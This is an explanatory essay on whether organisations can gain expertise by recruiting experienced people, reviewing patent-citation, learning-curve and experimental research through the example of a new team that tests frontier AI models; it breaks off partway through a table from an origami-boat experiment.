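# Learning by hiring: can an organisation recruit expertise instead of building it?

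## What is learning by hiring, and what is it meant to replace?

Learning by hiring means gaining knowledge by recruiting people who acquired it at another organisation. Economists and management researchers have often studied it among engineers and inventors, because patents can be used to trace their moves between employers. The alternative is for an organisation to learn from its own repeated work, which takes time and usually involves a fair number of mistakes.

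Suppose a newly founded team has to test a frontier model (one of the most capable AI models of its day) for dangerous capabilities next month, and nobody on the team has run such a test. The team can train its existing staff, who will make beginners' mistakes on a real model, or it can recruit someone who has run these tests elsewhere for years. Recruiting looks like the obvious choice for next month's test. The benefit by next year is less clear, because it depends on what the recruit brings from her former employer (the source) to her new one (the destination), and on who else ends up with it.

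### What the staff would otherwise have to learn

Training the existing staff relies on learning by doing, the improvement that comes from an organisation's own repeated work. Economists usually look for it in unit costs that fall as cumulative output grows. Benkard's *Learning and Forgetting* lists studies that documented it in military aircraft production as early as 1936. Making memory chips, for example, demands extreme precision and cleanliness, so engineers use information from each production run to adjust the next. Irwin and Klenow's *Learning-by-Doing Spillovers in the Semiconductor Industry* (1994) reports that as much as 90% of a new chip's early output can be faulty, and that the failure rate can fall below 10% with more production experience. Jovanovic (1995) puts the productivity gains from such learning at several hundred percentage points in some activities.

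Irwin and Klenow note that learning from experience may also require managers who monitor the process. A team that ran sixty tests but never reviewed the results might not run the sixty-first much better.

Borrowing the other organisation's manual would help, but some of what an experienced tester knows is tacit knowledge, which she cannot fully write down and others acquire by working alongside her or by practice. An example might be the suspicion that a model's low score comes from a broken test rather than a weak model. Song, Almeida and Wu (2003) argue in *Mobility of Engineers and International Knowledge Transfer* that the most valuable parts of a technology are often tacit, and that the firms holding them are often unwilling to share. A firm that wants such knowledge may therefore have to hire the people who have it.

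The economist Kenneth Arrow had also considered the movement of staff, but without relying on the idea of tacit knowledge. In *Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention*, Arrow (1962) asked why information is so hard to own. Anyone who uses information productively reveals at least part of it, and the law is only a partial barrier because nobody can say sharply where one item of information ends and a similar one begins. Arrow remarks, "Mobility of personnel among firms provides a way of spreading information."

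Arrow also pointed out that buyers cannot tell what a piece of information is worth until they have it, and by then they no longer need to pay for it. Hiring poses a similar problem, because a team without testers is badly placed to judge whether a candidate is good at testing or just confident.

### Whose head is it in?

"The team now knows how to test models" is a natural thing to say after the recruit's first week, and it may be false of everyone on the team except her. Herbert Simon, who worked on both organisations and human problem solving, warned against this way of talking. Simon (1989), in *Bounded Rationality and Organizational Learning*, a paper that a journal published in 1991, holds that all learning takes place inside individual heads. An organisation can therefore learn in only two ways: its members learn, or it takes in new members who know something that it did not have before.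 Simon's advice is to specify where in the organisation a piece of knowledge sits and who has learned it. Knowledge in the wrong place may not reach the people who have to make a decision, and it goes when its holder goes, unless she has taught others or left a usable record. (Simon's picture leaves out some of what makes an organisation competent, such as its plant and its routines, the repeated ways of working that several people carry out together and that no one of them holds whole.)

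Taking Simon's advice with the new tester, one can separate three things that she may bring:

1. **Her own skill.** She runs next month's test well because she has run many others.
2. **Her stock of ideas.** She knows particular test designs, and which approaches failed at her last employer.
3. **Something her colleagues learn and keep.** A year on, the people who worked beside her can run the test while she is on holiday, or after she has resigned.

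Singh and Agrawal (2010), in *Recruiting for Ideas*, distinguish a recruit's skills from her ideas and ask who uses the ideas. When the recruit herself keeps building on her earlier inventions, they prefer the term "hiring-to-exploit-ideas" to "learning by hiring", and their patent data suggest that this is a large part of what happens after a hire. Song, Almeida and Wu (2003), in *Learning-by-Hiring*, use "learning by hiring" more broadly, for any acquisition of knowledge by hiring experts from other firms. The broad sense is convenient for naming the practice, but it can hide whether colleagues learn from the recruit. Only what colleagues learn and keep can fully replace the organisation's own learning. Skills and ideas that stay with the recruit replace it only while she stays, and Singh and Agrawal point out that an employee who alone holds important knowledge may have considerable bargaining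 power.

Hiring for skill can still make sense if the whole job is one test next month, because skill may be all that the team needs. Simon, discussing US Steel's move into oil, thought it was often cheaper and quicker for a company to bring in new experts and dismiss the old ones than to retrain its staff on a large scale. He also claimed that becoming a world-class expert in any profession takes at least ten years of full-time effort. Hardly anyone can have spent ten years testing frontier models, so the figure isn't much use as a hiring criterion here, but it gives some idea of how slow training can be.

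Recruits can also bring a view of what the job is. Simon watched the founding in 1948 of the Economic Cooperation Administration, the US agency that ran the Marshall Plan. Some of its planners thought of the task as wartime supply to allies, others as investment banking, and others as a problem in the balance of trade. Each view implied a different organisation. Simon recalled that the view that prevailed in each part of the agency depended heavily on where that part recruited. He was one participant and he offers no data, but early hires could plausibly influence their colleagues in this way, for better or worse, even after they leave.

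### Can the destination take it in?

Whether colleagues learn anything from a recruit depends partly on the colleagues. The standard term for this idea, absorptive capacity, comes from Cohen and Levinthal's *Absorptive Capacity* (1990) and means an organisation's ability to recognise the value of outside knowledge, take it in and use it. They argue that this ability depends largely on what the organisation already knows, building their case from individual psychology. In one experiment they cite, students who already knew the programming language Pascal learned LISP much more effectively than students who started with LISP.

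An organisation's absorptive capacity is not simply the sum of its members' capacities. A firm may have an excellent specialist who follows outside developments and explains them to everyone else, but Cohen and Levinthal argue that the firm gains little if her colleagues lack the background to understand her.

Cohen and Levinthal also argue that a firm can buy absorptive capacity by hiring only to a limited extent when the new knowledge has to fit in with the firm's other activities. A recruit knows her field but not the firm's particular needs, its procedures or which colleagues know what. Much of this knowledge is tacit, and she can acquire it only by working there. They cite a 1982 study by Lee and Allen, who found considerable delays in integrating new technical staff.

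Their theory implies worse prospects for a late entrant, an organisation that begins a line of work after others have years of experience in it. In a fast-moving field, an organisation that has not invested early may fail to see why new developments matter, and each later attempt to build expertise costs it more. In the extreme case, which Cohen and Levinthal call "lockout", the organisation may never catch up, however valuable the knowledge it is missing.

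Song and colleagues start from the same concept but reach a more hopeful conclusion. They argue that experienced engineers add to the hiring organisation's base of related knowledge, which reduces the time and cost of absorbing more. If so, hiring can supply some of the capacity that an organisation needs to benefit from hiring.

These positions are probably closer than they look, at least for a new team. Cohen and Levinthal's doubts are mostly about fitting a newcomer into a firm with many activities and settled habits. A new testing team has few of either, so it might benefit from a recruit's skill sooner than an established firm would. But it might also learn from her more slowly, because few of her colleagues have enough background to do so. This is an inference from the theory, and neither pair of arguments tests it.

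Cohen and Levinthal observe that learning by doing makes a firm better at what it already does but doesn't add to the variety of knowledge it needs to do something relatively new. So where techniques change quickly, years of in-house practice are an imperfect standard for judging hiring.

### The learning curve: a worked illustration

A learning curve relates cumulative experience to the cost, time or error rate of the next unit of work. The usual formula is:

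cost of the nth round = a × n^(−b)

Here a is the cost of the first round, n is the number of rounds so far, including the present one, and b determines how steeply the cost falls. Each doubling of n multiplies the cost by 2^(−b).

The formula comes from T. P. Wright, who observed in 1936, as *Learning by Doing* (2011) recounts, that the labour needed for the nth airframe of a type is proportional to n^(−1/3), a fall of about 21% each time n doubles. Irwin and Klenow estimated an average fall of 20% per doubling over seven generations of memory chips between 1974 and 1992. *Industrial Policy in the Global Semiconductor Sector* (Goldberg, Juhász and colleagues, 2026) finds around 22% with more recent chip data. A fall of 20% is therefore a reasonable figure for these kinds of manufacturing. It is a guess that the testing of AI models follows any such curve, and the numbers below are only an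 illustration.

Suppose the first round costs 100 and the cost falls by 20% with each doubling of the number of rounds completed, so that b = 0.322. An incumbent's 64th round comes after six doublings and costs about 26. A newcomer has no experience of its own, but its recruits may carry over some fraction of the incumbent's 64 rounds.

| Who | n at the start | Cost of that round | Cost ten rounds later |
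|---|---|---|---|
| Newcomer, nothing carried over | 1 | 100 | 46 |
| Newcomer, a tenth carried over | 6.4 | 55 | 41 |
| Newcomer, half carried over | 32 | 33 | 30 |
| Incumbent | 64 | 26 | 25 |

Transferring a tenth of the incumbent's experience cuts the newcomer's cost from 100 to 55, about three-fifths of the way to the incumbent's 26, but the newcomer still pays roughly twice as much as the incumbent. Both results follow from the shape of the curve, on which the early doublings of experience take few rounds and the later ones take many. The relative gap doesn't depend on the choice of 64, because a newcomer with a fraction f of the incumbent's experience pays f^(−b) times the incumbent's cost, which is 2.1 times for a tenth and 1.25 times for a half.

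The small transfer looks more modest beside the last column. A newcomer with no recruits would get down to 55 between its sixth and seventh rounds, and after ten rounds it would be only about five points behind the newcomer that hired. In this example, carrying over a tenth saves a little over five rounds of practice. That isn't much if a round takes a week, but it might be a year or more if the team gets a round only when a developer has a new model to test. The transfer might be worth still more if a botched early round does real harm.

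### Is experience one quantity?

The calculation assumes that experience is a single quantity, a fraction of which can move with a recruit. This isn't absurd as a first approximation. Irwin and Klenow found that a chip firm learned three times as much from an additional unit of its own cumulative output as from an additional unit of another firm's. Experience gained in one firm was therefore evidently worth something in another.

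Their ratio covers every channel by which knowledge leaks between firms, so it does not measure the share that recruits carry. They also found that learning spilled over between countries just as much as within them. If engineers mostly changed jobs within their own countries, this counts slightly against the idea that their moves carried most of the learning. Goldberg and colleagues name cross-border recruitment of engineers as one likely source of international spillovers, alongside foreign investment and research collaborations, but say that their data cannot separate the sources.

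There is also evidence against treating experience as a single quantity, even within one firm. Irwin and Klenow found that experience with one generation of memory chips helped only weakly with the next, and the effect was marginally significant in just two of seven generations. Goldberg and colleagues, however, found learning that carries across technologies within a manufacturing plant. The two results come from different periods and kinds of chip, so they needn't conflict, but someone hiring a tester would want to know which her case resembles, since sixty-four rounds of testing last year's models might transfer almost fully to the next model or only slightly.

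In another 1962 paper, on learning by doing, Arrow concluded that people learn from experience in solving new problems, not repetitive ones, according to *Arrow's 'Learning by Doing' and Complexity Economics*. If he was right, counting rounds is the wrong way to measure learning. A recruit who worked on the incumbent's six strangest cases could bring much more than a tenth of what the incumbent learned, while one who ran the same routine test sixty times could bring less.

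The formula also leaves out Simon's question. The knowledge behind the newcomer's n of 6.4 may be hers alone. With her on the team, the second round costs about 53. If she resigns after the first round and her colleagues have learned nothing from her, it costs about 80, even assuming they learned as much from the first round as they would have by running it themselves.

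## Do hiring firms use what their recruits knew?

It is hard to tell how often a recruit's knowledge stays with her alone, because people in most jobs leave no dated record of which ideas they used and where they got them. Inventors leave such a record in their patents, so researchers have mostly studied those.

### How patents show a move and a flow of ideas

A patent names its inventors and usually the firm that owns it, gives the application date, and lists earlier patents relevant to the invention. Researchers can therefore infer when an inventor changed employers. If Firm A owns her 1987 patent and Firm B owns her 1989 patent, she probably moved in between. If Firm B's later patents cite what she invented at Firm A, somebody at Firm B has probably used her earlier ideas. Singh and Agrawal compare this to a doctoral student who cites his supervisor's papers. He may have learned the ideas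 by working with the supervisor rather than by reading, but the citations still indicate whose ideas they were.

Both inferences can be wrong. Patent records show a move only if the inventor patents at both firms, so they miss an engineer who stops patenting after she moves. Leaving her out understates how useful hiring is if she has become a technical manager who teaches others what she knows, and overstates it if her knowledge has gone out of date.

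Citations are also a noisy measure of knowledge flows. Applicants cite some patents only to distinguish their own invention from them or to avoid litigation, and patent examiners add others that the inventors may never have read. Singh and Agrawal could not remove the examiners' additions, because machine-readable data on them did not exist for the period they studied. They argue that keeping them has an advantage, because inventors sometimes have strategic reasons to omit a citation. They rely on earlier studies in which citations correlated quite well with actual flows of knowledge, at least in large samples.

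A more basic limitation is that a rise in citations after a move is only indirect evidence about know-how. Patents are public, so a firm can cite an inventor's patent without ever meeting her. Much of the tacit knowledge that makes her worth hiring also leaves no citation. If she teaches her new colleagues to spot a contaminated batch of chips, or tells them which approaches failed at her old firm, that may leave no trace in the patent record.

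### Regions, pairs of firms and an objection

Almeida and Kogut (1999) applied this method to important semiconductor inventions in *Localization of Knowledge and the Mobility of Engineers in Regional Networks*. They found that knowledge stayed local only in certain regions, particularly Silicon Valley, and tended to stay local where engineers moved more between firms within the region. They also found that a semiconductor firm that had hired an engineer cited her earlier patents significantly more than expected given the firm's technology.

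In *Overcoming Local Search Through Alliances and Mobility*, Rosenkopf and Almeida (2003) paired each of 74 semiconductor start-ups founded in the 1980s with every other firm in their sample, old or new, which gave 13,986 pairs. For each pair, they counted the inventors who had moved to the start-up from the other firm between 1980 and 1989. There were only 121 such moves. They then counted how often the start-up's patents of 1990–1995 cited the other firm's patents.

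Each move between two firms was associated with about 43% more citations, after adjustment for location, technology and how much both firms patented. (The published coefficient is 0.36 in a model of the logarithm of expected citations, and e^0.36 is about 1.43.) On average, alliances between firms were not significantly associated with citations. The association with moves was stronger when the two firms worked on dissimilar technologies.

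None of this shows that the moves caused the citations. A firm that plans to make a new kind of memory chip will read the patents on it and also try to hire their inventors. It might have cited those patents just as often if every inventor had turned down the job. This is a serious concern with Rosenkopf and Almeida's data, because moves were more than five times as likely between firms with similar technologies as between firms with dissimilar ones. They adjusted for similarity using the classes into which patent offices sort inventions, but two patents in the same class can cover quite different things.

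Singh and Agrawal split the objection into two parts. Some inventions are better than others, or more relevant to a particular firm, and these attract both citations and job offers for their inventors. A firm may also change direction, and then look for new ideas and new staff at the same time. Comparing citations before and after the move can remove the effect of a stable difference between inventions, which should be visible before anyone moves, but the effect of a change of direction that coincides with the move is much harder to remove.

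### Before and after the move

Singh and Agrawal started with US patents in all fields of technology, applied for between 1981 and 1990. They kept only patents with a single inventor, so it was clear whose idea each one was and who moved. They then selected those whose inventor changed firms between the third and the tenth year after the application, so that each patent had at least a couple of years on either side of the move.

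They could not observe exactly when an inventor moved, only that the move fell between her last patent at the old firm and her first at the new one. They took the midpoint of that gap and counted from the start of the calendar year it fell in. They dropped moves where the gap was longer than four years, which removed about 30% of the moves they had found. They estimate that the date is off by at most one year in about two-thirds of the remaining cases and by at most two years in the rest.

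Each recruit's patent then needed something to compare it with. For each one they chose a control patent with the same technology class and application year, also by a single inventor, but one who worked at a different firm and did not change firms in the following twelve years. They avoided controls from the recruit's old firm because she very likely knew her former colleagues' patents too, and might bring those ideas with her. This left 3,976 pairs. (The text of the 2010 working paper gives the total as 7,852 patents, but twice 3,976 is 7,952. That is also the number in its regression tables, and it fits the 95,424 yearly observations, twelve for each patent.)

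For both patents in a pair, they counted the citations each year from the firm that hired the recruit. The control's count shows how much that firm's interest in the technology was growing anyway. The averages are tiny because a particular firm rarely cites a particular patent in a given year, and did so in only about 1.8% of the observations.

| Citations per patent per year from the hiring firm | Before the move | After the move | Change |
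|---|---|---|---|
| Recruits' patents | 0.0140 | 0.0396 | 0.0256 |
| Control patents | 0.0051 | 0.0061 | 0.0010 |
| Difference | 0.0089 | 0.0335 | 0.0246 |

Someone who looked only at the years after the move would credit hiring with the whole gap of 0.0335. But the hiring firm already cited the recruits' patents nearly three times as often as the controls before it hired anyone, a gap of 0.0089. A difference-in-differences calculation subtracts the earlier gap from the later one:

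(0.0396 − 0.0061) − (0.0140 − 0.0051) = 0.0246

So a little over a quarter of the gap after the move had nothing to do with the move. The rest is roughly one extra citation a year for every forty patents the recruits had produced before they moved.

Singh and Agrawal's preferred estimate is a rise of 0.0283 citations a year, from a regression that compares each patent with itself over time and adjusts for its age and the calendar year. Recruits' patents received 0.0140 citations a year before the move, so this is a 202% rise, the working paper's headline figure. In the version published in 2011, the figure is 219%.

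The calculation depends on the assumption that, without the move, the hiring firm's citations of the two groups would have followed parallel paths. There was some reason to doubt this, because citations of the recruits' patents were already rising slightly relative to the controls in the two years before the move.

To deal with this, Singh and Agrawal built a second sample with stricter matching. A control patent now also had to resemble the recruit's patent in how many citations it had received before the move, both overall and from the hiring firm, and in how long the patent office had taken to grant it. The two inventors had to have similar career lengths and numbers of earlier patents. Singh and Agrawal found matches for only 2,543 of the recruits' 3,976 patents.

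Before the move, both groups in this sample received 0.0022 citations a year. Afterwards, the recruits' patents received 0.0345 and the controls 0.0049, a difference of 0.0296. The early climb also disappeared.

The stricter matching disproportionately removed patents that the hiring firm already cited heavily, so the second sample mostly describes recruits whose work the firm had barely used. Reassuringly, the two samples still give similar answers. The percentages are less robust because they depend on the starting level. In the stricter sample, the rise of 0.0296 is more than thirteen times the starting level of 0.0022, so the same method would give an increase of over 1,300%. The absolute figures are a better guide to how much changed than 202% or 219%.

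### Who does the citing?

A firm's citations can rise without any of its existing staff learning anything, if the recruit carries on with her own line of work. Singh and Agrawal checked this by leaving out the patents on which the recruit was an inventor. In the first sample, this cuts the post-move citation rate from 0.0396 to 0.0250 and the difference-in-differences from 0.0246 to 0.0100. On these raw averages, the recruit accounts for about 59% of the rise.

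In the stricter sample, the recruit's colleagues account for a larger share of the rise. Excluding the recruit's own use reduces the rise from 0.0296 to 0.0167 in the raw averages, or to 0.0161 in the regression, so she accounts for 44% or 46% of the full rise. Singh and Agrawal report this share as "almost half" in both versions of the paper.

They then also left out patents by the recruit's collaborators, meaning people who had shared an earlier patent with her. The regression estimate fell again, to 0.0095. Subtracting each figure from the one before it divides the whole rise into three parts:

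| Who cites the recruit's earlier patents | Extra citations per patent per year | Share of the rise |
|---|---|---|
| The recruit, alone or in a team | 0.0135 | 46% |
| People who had already shared a patent with her | 0.0066 | 22% |
| Everyone else at the hiring firm | 0.0095 | 32% |

So only about a third of the extra use came from people who had never shared a patent with the recruit. Song and colleagues had already found that inventors who moved built on their old firm's ideas more often than their new colleagues did. Singh and Agrawal also cite a working paper by Tzabbar and colleagues, in which a team at the hiring firm was significantly more likely to use a recruit's earlier invention if the recruit was on the team.

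Singh and Agrawal conclude that almost half of the rise "has nothing to do with learning at all". That may be too strong, because they count a patent as the recruit's own whenever she is among its inventors, even if four of her new colleagues worked on it with her. Those colleagues might have learned a good deal, and they would be better placed than most to carry on without her. So 46% could overstate the share of the rise that involved no learning by others, although we can't tell from the patent record by how much.

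They also expected the recruit's share to shrink quickly as her colleagues caught up, but it hardly did. When they split the years after the move into two-year periods, the recruit accounted for about half of the increased use right after she arrived, and for more than a third of the citations to her earlier patents throughout the first eight years. A firm that lost her in the seventh year could therefore lose a considerable part of its use of her earlier work, unless someone else took it up.

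This persistence may have less worrying explanations. Colleagues might absorb an idea so thoroughly that it becomes ordinary practice, and then stop citing the patent it came from. Singh and Agrawal point out that sharing knowledge takes inventors' time, so teaching a recruit's methods to twenty people would be wasteful if only two people in the firm had any use for them. They think managers should step in only if there is reason to believe that employees share less than would be best for the firm.

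### Why the comparison still doesn't prove causation

Singh and Agrawal prefer to say that hiring "facilitates" rather than "causes" the use of a recruit's ideas. Suppose a firm decides to enter a narrow field, then hires a specialist in that field for an unrelated project and starts using her patents at the same time, without her help. Singh and Agrawal's method would attribute the whole rise in use to the hire. A control patent from the same broad class would not reveal the firm's change of interest, because the new interest is much narrower than the class.

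The method is better at detecting whether the firm started using the ideas before the person arrived. That would appear as a rise in the years before the move, and the stricter sample shows none. The jump comes at about the estimated date of the move, as one would expect if the recruit brought the ideas with her. But the estimated dates can be off by a year or two, which limits how much can be concluded from the timing.

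Another difficulty is that firms presumably choose their recruits for good reasons, so the estimate applies to the kind of inventor they actually hire. If they first hire the people whose ideas they value most, the next candidate will tend to bring less than the average, and 202% will probably be too high a forecast for the next hire.

The method might also understate the effect. After the move, the hiring firm cited the control patents more often too, by 0.0092 a year in the regression on the stricter sample, and by 0.0054 when patents on which the recruit was an inventor are excluded. The cautious interpretation is that the firm was shifting towards the recruit's field anyway. Singh and Agrawal offer another interpretation, which they call speculative, that the recruit may have improved the firm's absorptive capacity for the whole field, so that it used more of other people's inventions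 as well. If they are right, subtracting the change in the controls removes part of what the recruit contributed.

Better evidence would come from moves that neither the firm nor the inventor chose. Singh and Agrawal suggest looking at workplace closures or changes in the law on non-compete agreements, which stop employees from joining a rival.

*Inventor Mobility After the Fall of the Berlin Wall* (Hünermund and Hipp, 2025) traced 25,218 East German inventors who were active in 1989–90, just before most of the country's organisations closed, restructured or were privatised. Inventors who wanted to continue generally had to find a new employer. For decades, the East German secret service had stolen technical knowledge from West German firms and passed it to researchers at home. Inventors in the fields that had benefited from this espionage were more likely to move to another organisation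 and to keep patenting after reunification.

Hünermund and Hipp tested whether the stolen knowledge itself made the difference by using variation in espionage that had little to do with the inventors, such as the sudden exit of informants. Their result suggests that access to useful knowledge affects who moves, which strengthens Singh and Agrawal's concern about selection more than it answers it. The study follows the inventors' careers, not the firms' use of their ideas, so it doesn't show what the new employers learned.

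### Does hiring change what firms produce?

Citations also don't show whether the recruit's ideas helped the firm. A firm could cite her old patents in a dozen new ones that never make money.

Some evidence comes from product decisions rather than patents. Rosenkopf and Almeida cite a 1997 study by Boeker of top managers who moved between semiconductor firms from 1976 to 1993. It found that the managers' earlier experience affected which products their new firms decided to launch. Launching a product is a real change in what a firm does, but a firm that had already decided on a product might well have looked for a manager who knew it.

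Outside knowledge can also raise output without anyone changing employer. Hünermund and Hipp report an estimate by Glitz and Meyersson that industrial espionage raised East German productivity by 9.5%. The secret service passed on information and sometimes physical objects, which East German engineers worked out how to copy. These engineers were numerous and well trained, so East Germany had plenty of absorptive capacity. The example suggests that hiring is one of several channels for outside knowledge, and that other channels may contribute to a rise in output after a hire.

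For AI, the most relevant evidence comes from online job histories. In *Understanding Interfirm AI Talent Flow Networks through Online Professional Profiles*, Li, Zheng and colleagues (2026) used a database of about 535 million employment records. They labelled a job as AI-related if its title or description contained any of 213 terms, then recorded who moved from one publicly listed firm to another between 2010 and 2022, treating the United States, Europe and Southeast Asia separately.

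They scored each firm's position with PageRank, a measure also used to rank web pages. A firm scores higher if it receives more AI workers, and if those workers come from firms that themselves receive many. AI hiring became more concentrated, with the top tenth of recruiting firms taking 55.8% of the moves in 2010 and 73.0% in 2022. But the firms at the centre changed fairly often. In the United States, about 73% of the central firms kept their place from one year to the next, compared with about 90% in the network of all other workers.

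Li and colleagues then asked whether a firm's position predicts its value. A one-standard-deviation rise in the PageRank score was associated with an enterprise value about 2.3% higher the following year, after accounting for the firm's assets, its cash, and the size of its AI and non-AI workforces. Enterprise value is roughly what it would cost to buy the whole company, including its debts. The association with earnings was smaller, at about 1.3%, and statistically weak.

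In the same regression, the number of AI employees had a slightly negative association with value. The number of AI staff, the firm's size and its position in the network all tend to rise together, so a regression can give unreliable estimates of their separate effects. The negative association therefore probably doesn't mean that AI staff make a firm worth less, and the same problem is a reason not to treat the 2.3% as the return on hiring from the right places.

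Li and colleagues come closer to a causal test when they look at sudden changes. They took firms whose ranking jumped sharply between 2013 and 2019 and matched each with a firm in the same market and industry that had a similar history but no jump. The two groups had shown no detectable difference in trend beforehand. Over the years after the jump, the firms that jumped were worth about 10% more than their matches, based on 136 jumps. The estimate is imprecise, with a standard error that implies a range from just above zero to about 21%. Revenue also rose, but the evidence for higher profit was inconclusive.

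This is more than a simple correlation, since the events happened in the right order and the firms looked alike at the start, but it doesn't establish that recruits' knowledge raised the firms' value. The firms that jumped also went on to employ more AI staff than their partners, so the comparison can't separate the effect of the recruits' origin from the effect of their number. Li and colleagues acknowledge that there may be a common cause, because a firm with improving prospects will attract both skilled workers and investors. A share price can also rise because a hire impresses investors, long before the recruit has passed on any knowledge.

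The study's coverage limits its use for the most advanced AI work. The network omits moves to and from OpenAI and Anthropic because neither had listed shares in those years, and the data end just as generative AI was coming into wide use. Li and colleagues suggest that future work should link what recruits did in their earlier jobs to the patents, products and technology their new firms later produce. Researchers could then test whether anyone other than the AI recruit uses what she knew, as Singh and Agrawal did for inventors.

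## When do colleagues learn from a recruit, and do they keep it?

Singh and Agrawal found that a recruit's colleagues take up some of her ideas, but their figures are averages over many firms and fields. An individual firm may learn a great deal from a recruit or almost nothing. To find out what makes the difference, Song and colleagues studied the patents of engineers who left US firms for firms in other countries.

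Song and colleagues used negative binomial regression, a standard method for counts, such as citations, that vary too widely for the simplest count models. Knowledge was more likely to reach the new employer if that firm was less "path dependent", meaning it relied less on its own past work. It was also more likely to reach the firm if the engineer's expertise was distant from the firm's own, and if she worked outside its core technologies. Engineers who moved abroad seemed to pass on knowledge about as well as those who moved within a country. They conclude that hiring is useful for exploring unfamiliar technology rather than for reinforcing what a firm already does well.

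### Distance and absorptive capacity

This conclusion seems hard to reconcile with Cohen and Levinthal's claim that a firm must already know something about a field to learn more about it. If they are right, colleagues should learn least from the recruit whose field is furthest from theirs.

Both can be true, because distance has two effects. When a recruit's expertise is further from her colleagues', more of it is new to them, but they can follow less of it. Let d be the distance, from 0 (they already know everything she knows) to 1 (they can't understand any of it). If a share d of her knowledge is new to them, and they can follow a share 1 − d of what is new, they learn d × (1 − d) of her knowledge. That share is 0.09 at a distance of 0.1, 0.25 at 0.5 and 0.09 at 0.9.

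The formula is invented, but any rule with these two effects has a peak somewhere in between. Firms that patent and can attract engineers from the United States presumably know a fair amount already. If most of them were at distances below the peak, learning would increase with distance, even though absorptive capacity limited what each of them could learn.

Another, less encouraging explanation is that a recruit outside the firm's core areas may have more freedom to carry on as before. Song and colleagues also count the recruit's own use of her earlier ideas, which she needs no help to understand. The firm's patents could therefore draw heavily on her old work while her colleagues learned very little.

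Erin Fahrenkopf's doctoral dissertation, *Knowledge Transfer by Employees Across Firm Boundaries* (2017), has a result that seems to be the opposite of Song and colleagues' finding. Fahrenkopf followed inventors who joined US makers of laser devices between 1960 and 2005. An inventor counted as a fit when her earlier patents matched the technology the firm was developing at the time, so the same person could fit in some years and not in others. Firms used an inventor's earlier work considerably more when she was a fit. The coefficient is 1.20, which implies about three times as many citations a year if the model predicts the logarithm of expected citations, as such models usually do.

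The two studies probably measure different things. Song and colleagues looked at how far the recruit's expertise was from the firm's existing expertise, whereas Fahrenkopf looked at how well the recruit matched the firm's current plans. A firm that has just decided to make its first laser can hire a laser specialist whose expertise is far from its past work but close to its present work. Together, the results favour hiring for a line of work that a firm has committed to but not yet mastered, although neither study tests that combination directly.

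The recruit's reasons for moving may also matter. Fahrenkopf interviewed 19 scientists and engineers at a laser conference in 2014. Those who had moved for a better opportunity reported using their earlier experience more than those who had moved to escape bad conditions.

### Which inventors do other firms hire away?

Employers' hiring choices give another clue to which knowledge is usable elsewhere. In *Markets for Inventors*, Palomeras and Melero (2010) studied which IBM inventors other firms hired away, using patents to track the moves and to describe what each inventor knew. They reasoned that an inventor tends to move when her knowledge is worth more to another firm than to IBM. Where patent protection is strong, the other firm can't simply copy her old inventions, so she is valuable to it mostly for what she may invent next.

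Inventors who did higher-quality work were more likely to leave, but those whose knowledge was worth most when combined with that of others were less likely to. Palomeras and Melero explain that such an inventor may have learned one part of a project while her colleagues learned the rest. The team may also have developed routines that a new employer can't reproduce without hiring the whole group.

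Expertise in IBM's core areas had a weaker effect on the chance of a move, and reduced it where IBM did not dominate the field. Palomeras and Melero see two opposing forces here. Many colleagues in a core area know much the same things, so IBM loses little when one leaves. But their knowledge also depends heavily on IBM's own procedures, which makes it harder to use elsewhere.

An employer who looks only at the quality of a candidate's past work might therefore choose badly, because an excellent inventor's knowledge may be useful only alongside particular colleagues. The evidence is indirect, since it shows whom other firms hired, not what those firms learned. IBM may also have tried harder to keep the inventors whose colleagues depended on them. But if employers pick people whose knowledge is useful without their old teams, studies of inventors who moved will tend to overstate what a firm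 would gain from hiring an inventor at random.

### Do the people already there improve?

Patent citations show whether a firm uses a recruit's ideas, but not whether her colleagues do better work of their own. In *Learning by Hiring*, Slavova, Fosfuri and De Castro (2016) looked for such an improvement in 94 US chemical engineering departments. They used annual directories to track every full-time, tenure-track member of staff from 1996 to 2004, including those who never patented.

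For each department and year, the researchers added up the recent arrivals, giving more weight to those who had published in journals with a higher impact factor (a measure of how often other articles cite a journal). They then counted the incumbents' (existing staff's) publications two years later, weighted by citations. They left out any written with the newcomers, so a productive newcomer could not raise the figure through her own work. They also compared each department with itself over time, which removes stable differences between departments, such as reputation.

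Hiring had no detectable effect on the incumbents as a whole. But this average conceals two opposite results. When a department went from no hiring to an average amount, the performance of incumbents who had arrived two to five years earlier rose by 2.3%, and that of incumbents who had been there longer fell by 2.5%. The longer-serving group produced about three-quarters of the incumbents' citation-weighted output, so a small decline among them was enough to offset the gain among the others. (Converting the published coefficients in the usual way gives larger effects, of roughly +14% and −5%. With either pair of figures, the gain and the loss come close to cancelling out.)

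Slavova and colleagues offer two explanations for the gain among more recent staff. These staff may learn more from newcomers because their habits are less settled and they probably talk to newcomers more. They may also compare themselves with the newcomers and work harder, which needn't involve learning. The pattern held when the analysis included only associate and full professors, so competition among junior academics for permanent posts isn't the whole explanation. The pattern could still reflect more general rivalry.

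The decline among longer-serving staff is harder to interpret. Some may have found the newcomers disruptive. Others may have spent their time writing papers with the newcomers, which the study doesn't count. Leaving out joint papers is the right way to separate the newcomers' output from everyone else's, but it also omits the work in which a colleague is most likely to learn something.

Incumbents benefited more in departments where people already worked together. Slavova and colleagues measured collaboration as the share of all possible pairs of department members who had published together in the previous five years. The average was about 3%, which in a department of 13 people is two or three pairs out of 78. The benefit was statistically distinguishable from zero only at high levels of collaboration. It also shrank as a department's research covered more subjects, and became negative in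 the most diverse departments. They suggest that in a diverse department, what a newcomer knows tends to stay among the few people in her own area.

None of this rules out the possibility that improving departments hire more. A department that has just won a large grant might recruit three professors and also give its younger staff better equipment. Measuring performance two years after the hiring reduces this problem but doesn't remove it.

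### An experiment with paper boats

Chance decides who moves in a laboratory experiment, so improving groups can't attract better newcomers. Fahrenkopf, Guo and Argote (2020), in *Personnel Mobility and Organizational Performance*, had groups of three people fold as many origami boats as they could in short timed periods. According to a university article by Wedel (2021), *Practical experience is important in a job*, 309 people took part, in 62 recipient groups and 41 donor groups. (An earlier draft in Fahrenkopf's dissertation gives 328 people.)

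The recipient groups learned a routine with nine folds, and the donor groups learned a better one with five. Some groups worked as "generalists", each member folding whole boats alone. Others worked as "specialists" on an assembly line, each member doing one part of the job. Halfway through, the researchers replaced a randomly chosen member of each recipient group with a randomly chosen donor.

The group had to choose one of the two routines in each of two further work periods. The choice wasn't obvious because, as Wedel explains, the routine with five folds was more complicated and a half-finished boat looked nothing like a boat.

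The regression in Fahrenkopf's dissertation implies these average numbers of boats per group:

| Newcomer and group | First period after the move | Second period | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generalist joins generalists | 8.4 | 18.1 | 9.7 |
| Specialist joins generalists | 6.4 | 9.5 | 3.1 |
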